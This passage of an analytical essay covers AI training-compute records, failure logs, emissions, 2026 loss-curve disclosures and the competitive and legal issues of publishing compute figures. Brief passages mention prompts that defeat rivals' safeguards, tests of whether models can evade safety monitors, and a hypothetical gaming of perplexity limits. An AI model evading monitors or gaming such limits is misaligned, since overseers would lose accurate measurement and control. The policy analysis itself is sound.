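Researchers also introduced errors into the parameter counts deliberately to see which kinds affected the results. Multiplying every count by the same factor hardly changed the exponent for model size in the loss formula. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model, which distorts the smallest models most, produced exponents from 0.20 to 0.48. Omitting the embeddings is an error of this second kind. Developers may therefore do little harm by publishing a slightly wrong counting formula if they apply it to every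 model, but omitting something that matters only in small experiments can mislead everyone who extrapolates from them.

Developers of leading models have mostly stopped using the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and Beam on about 1,000 per active parameter. Developers accept a less efficient training run because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers. But they still fit curves to small runs, so the counting problem can recur.

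### Records of failures and restarts

The 114-page logbook of OPT-175B, which Meta trained in late 2021 to match GPT-3, is the most detailed early record of what happens in a training run, as opposed to what a scaling law predicts. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that during two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines.

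The run was also unstable. The loss sometimes shot up instead of falling, and the team then went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and lowered the learning rate. They learned which warning signs came before these spikes and used them to choose a safe checkpoint. They also recorded remedies that failed, such as switching to a simpler training algorithm, which soon stopped making progress. Another team could reuse these notes directly, although Zhang and colleagues point out that they could not test most of the changes separately. Some of the recoveries in the logbook might therefore have happened without the changes that preceded them.

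According to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI released the notes to help other researchers build on the work and to disclose the computing power and human effort behind it. An independent set of notes titled *OPT-175B* combines Meta's total of 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP with the reported speed of each chip and concludes that the system was training for only 52–59% of the time.

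Meta's total for OPT also shows why a record needs a counting rule. For 175 billion parameters and the planned 300 billion tokens, the standard formula of 6 operations per parameter per token gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Using 8 operations gives 4.2 × 10^23, which is close to Meta's figure, so that figure probably includes recomputation. Comparing it with a modern total that leaves recomputation out would overstate OPT's compute by about a third.

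BLOOM's team also kept a public chronicle, and had an easier time. One or two of its 384 chips failed each week, and spare machines took over automatically. The loss spiked only once, and the model quickly recovered. The team attributed earlier instabilities to a 16-bit number format with a limited range of values, and switching to a 16-bit format with a wider range solved the problem. Other developers can easily apply this lesson, since they only have to choose the right format and a chip that supports it.

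*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is the best public record for a much larger cluster. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. The table groups the other 419 by cause.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11% |
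| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares here are calculated from Meta's counts because the paper's figure for faulty GPUs, 30.1%, is wrong. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3%. With that correction, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64% of the unexpected interruptions, not the 58.7% given in the paper. Readers can correct the mistake only because Meta published the counts as well as the percentages.

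Training was interrupted unexpectedly about every three hours, but it needed significant staff intervention only three times in the whole period. Meta credits automation and describes the tools that located faulty or slow chips. It also found that training slowed by 1–2% in the midday heat, and that the data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused together.

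Engineers elsewhere have used these figures to design their own systems. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes software that keeps training going through interruptions, cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for the Llama run. That is close to the 2.8-hour average for all 466 interruptions, while the average for unexpected ones alone was 3.1 hours. The difference between these averages is small, but it would be large for a cluster with more planned maintenance.

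Readers can compare records from clusters of different sizes by failures per chip per day. The table lists this rate for four runs.

| Run | Chips | What the team counted | Per 1,000 chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Restarts caused by hardware | About 1.8 |
| BLOOM | 384 | GPU failures | 0.4–0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | Unexpected interruptions traced to hardware | About 0.4 |
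| Beam | 6,144 | All restarts | About 0.8 |

OPT's rate is by far the worst, and Meta seems to have improved a great deal between OPT and Llama 3. The other differences are hard to interpret because the teams counted different things. A planner could still use the table for rough estimates. At Llama 3's rate, a month on 2,000 chips would bring about 22 hardware failures.

There is some direct evidence that teams do better when they learn from such records. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two large training runs. In the earlier run, restarts from old checkpoints wasted a lot of training. When training a 123-billion-parameter model a month later, the engineers saved checkpoints more often, added a way to save progress before stopping a job, and lost much less work. Because both runs belonged to the same organisation, this is stronger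 evidence for keeping records than for publishing them.

### Energy and emissions

BLOOM's published records also covered carbon emissions. The team estimated that training had emitted about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent: 25 from the energy used by the training itself, 45 from equipment that was switched on but idle, and 11 from manufacturing the hardware. Some of the same researchers later revised the total. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) kept the figure for training energy, at 24.7 tonnes, but put the total with manufacturing and operations at 50.5 tonnes.

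The BLOOM team also estimated that the final run caused 37% of the project's emissions, and that trial models, evaluation and other work caused the rest. If the percentage refers to the 25 tonnes from training energy, the whole project emitted about 67 tonnes. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues had estimated that experiments, baselines and downtime brought total emissions to roughly twice those of the final run.

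Readers can infer little about compute from a model's emissions unless the developer also publishes the energy used. BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours and OPT 324, yet BLOOM emitted about a third as much because it was trained in France, which generates most of its electricity from nuclear power. *LLaMA* (2023) therefore compares models as if all of them had used average American electricity, which emits 385 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, BLOOM would have emitted more than OPT, 167 tonnes compared with 125.

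Outside estimates can go wrong for the same reason. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, about three to four times the published figures, because its model assumes the wrong location and electricity supply. Researchers can find such errors using published accounts, but these accounts are rare. Wang and colleagues found any environmental figure for less than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

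Some newer projects have continued BLOOM's approach. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a model trained on Jean Zay, the French supercomputer that BLOOM also used. The study adds up a year of emissions for one part of the machine, including its manufacture, cooling and backup power. It then assigns Lucie about 5% of the total, or 21.1 tonnes, in proportion to its 574,564 GPU-hours. This method gives every project a share of the emissions from idle time and the building, but it also makes a project's footprint depend partly on how busy the other users were.

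### Failed runs and experiments in open projects

The fullest recent accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its OLMo models with their code and data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists energy, carbon and water for each model's final run. The 13-billion-parameter version used about twice as much energy as the 7-billion version but more than four times as much water, because the power supply at its data centre used more water per kilowatt-hour.

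These figures still left out the work before the final runs. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) added it for a series of OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters, and found that development had cost about as much as the final runs. For the next generation, Olmo 3, the proportion was much higher. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published this breakdown:

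| Olmo 3 activity | Chip-hours | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million (Nvidia H100) | 647 |
| Development, including failed runs | 6.85 million (Nvidia H100) | 2,757 |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.87 million (half-chips of the AMD MI250X) | 675 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | | 172 |

Development took 82% of Olmo 3's H100 hours. Its share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, and above 90% in every later stage. Each stage has its own settings and data to try out, and Olmo 3 had at least six stages. A team that budgeted only for the final run would need more than five times as much computing as it expected. Development may also take most of the computing at the largest companies. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs took only 10–23% of research computing spending at three of them.

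Olmo 3's published breakdown covers reinforcement learning, for which hardly any public figures exist. The model comes in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that answers directly. At 32 billion parameters, post-training the reasoning version used 17 times as much energy as post-training the direct version. Generating trial answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, took 87% of that energy, while the chips that did the training spent about three quarters of their time waiting. Another team could use these numbers to decide how many chips to assign to generating answers and how many to training.

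Publishing the method also lets outsiders find its weak points. The researchers' emissions estimate of 675 tonnes for synthetic data matches a calculation that uses the overhead and electricity mix of the project's Texas data centre. But the data came from Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, so the true figure may be somewhat different.

Olmo 3's development total combines failed runs with planned experiments, so a reader cannot tell how much compute went to mistakes that another team might avoid. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, handles this better by opening a public page for each experiment. Its researchers record their expectations there before the run starts, and the page remains if the experiment fails. In 2025 the project also published long retrospectives on its main models. The one on its 32-billion-parameter model describes repeated loss spikes and several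 failed remedies before a change to the attention layers, made partway through training, solved the problem.

Other open developers publish less, but some of what they publish is practical. The team that trained K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, had hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) says they kept four spare machines alongside the 60 in use and saved 360 checkpoints, so that they would lose little time to a failure. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a project that trained on a new cluster, warns that new machines have more faulty chips and need more maintenance. It also notes that complete logbooks are rare and cites OPT's, by then three years old, as an example of a complete one.

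### Why companies share safety lessons but not compute

Most leading companies don't disclose how much compute they use to train their models, but some have agreed to share safety information with each other. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

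Companies have reasons to share weaknesses in their safeguards while keeping their compute records private. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on a rival's model too, so each company benefits from early warnings. A company loses little by reporting a weakness it is about to fix, and a serious incident at one company could bring public anger and new laws for all of them. But rivals can use a published compute record for a long time, and the company that publishes it gets no protection in return.

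The agreement also limits the information to its members, whereas anyone could read the OPT logbook. A university group training its own model learns nothing directly from the agreement, and the public cannot tell how much the companies share or whether they act on what they learn.

The Forum's approach might work for some operating lessons. Meta traced six of its interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Companies that buy similar chips would like to know how often this happens, and sharing the rate would reveal almost nothing about a model's design.

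### What the records leave out

Nearly all these records come from projects that succeeded. A team that abandons a model halfway seldom writes a paper about it, so planners who rely on published accounts will probably underestimate how often large runs fail. Open projects and Meta are also over-represented. Nobody outside the companies with the most compute knows whether they have fewer problems or different ones.

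Even a frank account may cover only part of the work. Meta's table of interruptions covers 54 days of one run and leaves out the experiments before it. The OPT logbook starts with the main run, although Meta AI acknowledged that research and experimentation can take ten times the resources of training the final model.

Lessons from one run may not hold for a larger one. BLOOM's team saved a checkpoint every three hours, which was harmless with one or two failures a week. With an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, as in the Llama run, the same interval would waste roughly 40% of the cluster's time. Failure rates also do not rise in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* also cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. At a proportional rate, a job on 16,384 chips would fail every half hour, far more often than the Llama run did.

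Similarly, a published scaling law is safest for developers who plan to train in the same way as the runs behind it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) takes formulas fitted only to runs with the same number of tokens per parameter and tests them on runs with other ratios. On average, Kaplan's formula explained only half of the variation in the new runs, and Chinchilla's explained 78%.

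Training methods also change, so records from 2022 contain nothing useful about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Newer records differ widely. In Olmo 3, post-training specific to the larger reasoning model took about 9% as many GPU-hours as training its base model, while Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign took more than twice as many as its pretraining. A developer who used either project to estimate post-training compute for a new reasoning model could be wrong by a factor of 20.

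### What a useful retrospective would contain

The cases above suggest what a team should record if it wants others to learn from its project. The last column of the table gives the experience each item is based on.

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | The formula, which parameters it includes, and whether the total includes recomputation | Omitted layers caused much of the Kaplan–Chinchilla gap, and OPT's total is ambiguous |
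| Small experiments | Size, tokens, compute and final loss of every run used to fit a scaling law | Epoch AI had to reconstruct part of DeepMind's data |
| Hardware and time | Chip type and number, number format, GPU-hours, start and end dates | Outsiders could estimate OPT's uptime only within a range |
| Interruptions | Counts by cause, planned and unplanned, with the period and number of chips | Llama 3's counts let readers correct its percentages and compare it with other runs |
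| Changes during the run | What went wrong, what the team tried, and which remedies failed | OPT's and Marin's failed remedies can save others from repeating them |
| Compute by stage | Final runs, experiments, failed runs and data generation on separate lines | Olmo 3's final runs were only 18% of its H100 hours |
| Energy | Measured kilowatt-hours, data-centre overhead and electricity source | BLOOM and OPT change places when the electricity source is the same |
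| Abandoned work | Runs and models that the team never released, and why it stopped | Published records rarely include them |

A team can fill in most of these fields from logs it already keeps. Failed and abandoned runs are harder to report, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and people have reasons to call a failed run an experiment. A team would avoid this argument by listing every run that used more than 1% of the final run's compute, with its purpose, the compute it used and the reason it ended.

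## What a published figure tells competitors

A company that filled in every field of that retrospective would show its rivals in detail how it works. A single total in FLOP would reveal much less, but rivals can combine it with what they already know. How much publishing helps rivals therefore depends on which figures a company releases together.

### Working backwards from a total

Suppose a company announces that it trained a new chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes nothing else. A rival can use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate how much text the model learned from. It knows the training compute (C), so it only needs to guess the number of active parameters (N) to calculate the number of training tokens (D).

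The chatbot's speed and price give some basis for that guess, since a bigger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. The rival times the chatbot, looks up the price per million tokens, and compares both with models whose size it knows. If it settles on 100 to 200 billion active parameters, then D = C / 6N gives:

3 × 10^25 / (6 × 100 billion) = 50 trillion tokens

3 × 10^25 / (6 × 200 billion) = 25 trillion tokens

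That is between 125 and 500 tokens per parameter, far above the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended. Even from this rough estimate, competitors can infer that the company probably chose to use extra training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to serve.

If the company added that the run took 25 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, the rival could also work out utilisation. The chips could have performed 8.9 × 10^25 operations in that time at their 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 34%. If the company also gave start and end dates 60 days apart, the rival could divide 25 million chip-hours by 1,440 hours to estimate that the cluster had about 17,400 chips.

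| Figures the rival has | What it can work out | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total and capability scores | Algorithmic efficiency compared with its own | 3 times better, if the rival would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the same scores |
| Compute total and a guess at active parameters | Training tokens | 25–50 trillion |
| Compute total and chip-hours | Utilisation | 34% |
| Chip-hours and dates | Average size of the cluster | 17,400 chips |

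The comparison in the first row is usually the most valuable. Large developers fit scaling laws, the subject of Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), to their own models, so they can estimate how much compute their own methods would need to match a competitor. Epoch AI does something similar for the whole industry, combining capability scores with training compute to separate gains due to larger runs from those due to better software.

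A rival that used three times the published amount of compute to train a comparable model learns that a threefold saving is possible, though not how to achieve it. Knowing this can still be worth a lot of money, because it gives the rival's research director a reason to look for a better method before ordering more chips.

### What the rival still does not know

The rival can learn almost nothing from the total about the methods it would need to copy. The 50 trillion tokens could be 50 trillion different tokens used once in training, or 10 trillion used five times. The rival can't tell where the text came from, how much of it another model generated, or how the company rewarded the model during reinforcement learning. It also can't tell whether the threefold gap comes from better data, a better design or a teacher model whose computing power the total leaves out.

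Even the token count depends on which computation the published figure includes. If a fifth of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, pretraining used only 2.4 × 10^25, and the estimate falls to between 20 and 40 trillion tokens. The guess at model size is even less reliable, because prices include an unknown profit margin and speed depends on the chips, the number format and how many customers share each chip.

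Vladimir Nesov's revised guesses about Anthropic's Opus 4 series, in the discussion under backslashN's post, are an example of this kind of reasoning. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which implies 78 trillion tokens. After a one-sentence statement about the 2026 models from Anthropic's McCandlish, Nesov switched to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which implies 27 trillion tokens, about two thirds less.

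But Nesov had to change several assumptions at once, including the efficiency of the chips that serve the model, to make the new total fit the model's price. A different combination would have fitted equally well. A rival with its own large models could make better guesses than an outsider can, but it would still have more unknowns than figures.

### How secrecy became normal

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters), training data (300 billion tokens) and compute (about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP). It stopped publishing such figures with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

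Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for withholding details at the time and that safety would become more important as models improved. Competition is also the more convincing reason to withhold a compute total, because knowing how many operations went into training a chatbot doesn't help anyone misuse it. The safety argument is stronger if the worry is that other developers will build equally powerful models with fewer precautions.

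The GPT-4 report did include a curve of loss against compute, with loss measured on code from OpenAI's internal codebase. The report gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not convert any point on the curve into FLOP. They could still see that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

OpenAI's staff kept using their internal codebase as a test. A page of notes titled *GPT 4.5* quotes them calling it their best one, because they know it isn't public and so can't be in the training data. They also explained that each whole-number step in a GPT model's name had meant a hundredfold increase in compute. A rival could once have roughly estimated a model's compute from its name, but that no longer works, because outside estimates suggest GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

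Other companies became secretive too. Two months after the GPT-4 report, Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model. Anthropic later attributed a jump in its Mythos Preview model's capabilities to human research, not help from AI, but would not describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive". According to a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail than it gave the public.

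### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to an internal model that the company had not released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more important.

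Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the loss. A loss of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e^(−L).

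The table converts the approximate values from the post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), into probabilities.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

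METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration by leaving out the unreleased model and fitting two straight lines to the other points, with a break in February 2026. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take just under one at the later rate.

The factor of seven depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledged its test data was limited. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. A small test set seems unlikely to explain a change this large, though it could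 easily shift individual points.

Larger runs alone would be a surprising explanation for the acceleration, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), an outsider using public information, proposed the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud. Spud appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve contains two years of delayed progress and may not continue. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim it is certain.

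### What rivals could learn from the curve

The curve confirmed a weakness at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that the company released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 nearly three years apart, yet their base models had almost the same loss. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. A competitor could have used this information in 2024 to decide where to invest, but by late 2026 it was mostly out of date. The most recent points on the curve, including the one for the unreleased model, were more sensitive.

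Rivals could also learn how OpenAI's models were related from their losses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. OpenAI had never confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, but such similar losses suggest that all three share a pretrained model, perhaps with small changes.

The curve did not reveal how OpenAI compared with its rivals, because they have no access to OpenAI's private code and can't test their own models on it. OpenAI also left out training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, but that would also show competitors how quickly OpenAI's methods were improving.

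### Anthropic's curve and its compute statement

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law study, presented the company's own loss curve as a response "in kind". It runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. The two companies tested their models on different data and reported the results in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

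Techkoll reports that, in METR's comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A third company could conclude that Anthropic had been improving its pretraining during the years when OpenAI was not.

On the same day, McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reported that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to publishing this but thought the subject too important to keep secret. One reason was that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, so people who watched only compute would misjudge how fast AI was advancing.

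McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. A competitor that had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match the capability of a model below the limit would learn that Anthropic was at least three times as efficient, but not whether the true factor was 4 or 20. It also could not calculate utilisation or cluster size, because the statement contained no chip-hours or dates.

Pachocki and McCandlish both said that disclosure would harm their companies, but neither estimated how much, so outsiders have little basis for judging the harm. Both companies also published when the data reflected well on them, since OpenAI's loss had just started to fall steeply and Anthropic appeared unusually efficient. OpenAI had not published the curve while it was flat. Voluntary disclosure may therefore give the public a more favorable picture than regular reporting would.

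### The case for loss as a shared measure

Pachocki wanted developers to go beyond transparency and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's tools for checking a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

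A model that learns to predict text well during pretraining has in effect found a compact description of it, and Pachocki believes surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress at this. If so, pretraining loss would be a single measure of general ability, and it would remain meaningful even if AI systems did most of the research. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute total does not, and a commentator called Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers it for this reason.

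Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The biggest is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The table shows Kaplan's comparison, as reported by Faisal. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
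|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss and capability also diverged in Anthropic's own models, as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training.

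Other evidence supports the main objection, though loss is still useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. In that case, a competitor that knew only a company's loss would miss about half of the company's progress.

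In a lightly reviewed research note, METR researchers offered a related hypothesis for why broad capability indexes show no sudden acceleration in 2026. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens to work through a problem, and that using them better improves test results without changing the loss much.

A more practical problem is comparing losses between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. Another model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well. Its loss per token is 900 / 1,300 ≈ 0.69, which would put it inside the range Pachocki expects to bring transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss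 by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

Companies could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. still support the proposal, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic progress. They think an independent body could easily create a shared test set.

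A shared test set would make the figures more useful, but it would also reveal more to competitors. Each company would learn how far its pretraining was ahead of or behind everyone else's, which the curves from November and December don't show. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish without too much competitive harm partly because nobody can compare their numbers.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Publishing a released model's capability score tells competitors little, because they can test the model themselves. The estimate of research speedup is much more sensitive, as Anthropic's dealings with METR had already shown.

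### The case for secrecy, and some compromises

The usual argument for secrecy is that a company that spent years improving its methods should not help others catch up. Anthropic applied this argument broadly when METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

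Companies could lose less of their advantage by publishing late. The compute total for a year-old model reveals methods that competitors may already have matched. But with a one-year delay, nobody outside OpenAI would have seen the acceleration of February 2026 until February 2027 at the earliest, long after it mattered for decisions about new rules. A shorter delay, or one that ends when the company releases its next major model, would be a better compromise.

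Coarser rounding makes it harder for a rival to estimate the amount of training data, while still giving the public a useful total. Suppose the company in the first example rounded its total to 1, 3 or 10 times a power of ten. It would still publish 3 × 10^25, but readers would know only that the true total was between about 1.7 and 5.5 × 10^25. The rival's estimate of the training data would widen from 25–50 trillion tokens to 14–91 trillion, which is too imprecise to copy. The published total would be within a factor of two of the true one, which is more accurate than many outside estimates.

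A more serious concern is that a published figure could help foreign rivals, and rounding the figure does little to prevent this. A government that wants its own leading model would like to know how many chips it needs, and it could estimate this roughly from McCandlish's statement. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. backslashN concludes that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to produce dangerous models, which would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

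Secrecy would not remove that danger and would only keep the people who design such agreements from learning about it. A foreign developer could still find out by running its own experiments, and a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a company's code would not need a published compute figure. The information would mostly help rivals who were skilled enough to use it but had not yet learned it themselves.

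Some people also fear that disclosure would encourage companies to race. A company that discovered it was behind might hurry and cut back on safety testing. Secrecy can have the same effect, because companies may guess too high when they don't know the true figures. A competitor that overestimated Claude's compute, as McCandlish thinks outsiders do, might buy more chips than it needed to keep up. It is unclear which effect is stronger, but the answer probably depends on whether the true figures are higher or lower than competitors expect.

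If all companies published at once, that would answer part of the objection, because each would learn something in return for the information it gave away, which doesn't happen when a company publishes alone. Something fairly close to this happened in late 2026, when OpenAI published first, Mowshowitz and others publicly asked Anthropic and Google to follow, and Anthropic did so within two weeks. Even a simultaneous exchange wouldn't be equal, since the company with the most efficient methods has the most to lose.

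Confidential filing lets an outside body see exact figures without revealing them to competitors. Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing parts. This is a useful safeguard, though the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust. Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside knowledge, that the full version contained Anthropic's loss figures. If Calvin was right, Anthropic published those figures in December after considering them too sensitive in November.

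### Competition law

Companies that want to exchange figures also have to consider competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging sensitive information can break these laws even without an agreement on prices, because rivals who know each other's plans have less reason to compete.

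In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had merely told each other their latest prices on request. The market had few sellers, so the exchange tended to stabilise prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the court added that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can make markets more efficient. Judges therefore have to consider the industry and the kind of information exchanged. The best-known cases concern prices, so it is uncertain how a court would treat training compute figures.

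Old figures about finished models are probably the safest to publish. A competitor can learn little about a company's prices next year from the compute used for a chatbot already on sale. It is riskier to publish plans, such as the number of chips on order, the start date of the next training run or the share of chips that will serve customers. A competitor could use these to predict the company's capacity and decide whether to cut its own prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat current and future production capacity as sensitive for similar reasons.

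Customers, researchers and new competitors can all see a published figure, while a private exchange helps only the companies that take part. EU guidance therefore treats genuinely public information more leniently, although companies can still break the law by using public announcements to signal their plans to each other.

Trade associations often send data to an independent body that publishes only averages. US antitrust authorities used to give some protection to such surveys in health care, and other industries relied on the same guidance. The data had to be at least three months old and come from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023.

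Averages would also hide little in an industry with so few leading companies. Suppose three companies report an average of 4 × 10^25 FLOP per model, and one of them used 2 × 10^25. The total is 12 × 10^25, so that company knows the other two used 10 × 10^25 between them. If it can guess one of their figures from a model's price and speed, it can calculate the other from that guess.

Agreeing on a limit is legally riskier than publishing data. Companies that promised each other not to train models below a certain loss would be agreeing to hold back their products, and a good motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let companies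 decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

Governments can remove much of this risk by requiring disclosure. If every large developer must report the same figures by the same date, the companies don't need an agreement among themselves, and none of them has to go first.

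## What the law requires companies to report

No law in force in December 2026 requires AI companies to publish the training compute of their models. The European Union collects the figures and keeps them confidential. California uses a compute total to decide which companies have safety duties but does not ask them to report it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government had a reporting rule for about a year and dropped it in January 2025.

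| Rule and status | Who it covers | Compute information and timing | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification (in force) | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Estimated total, within two weeks | European Commission | No, apart from a list of the models |
| EU AI Act, documentation (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones | Compute, training time and energy, on request | EU and national authorities | No |
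| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | None | – | – |
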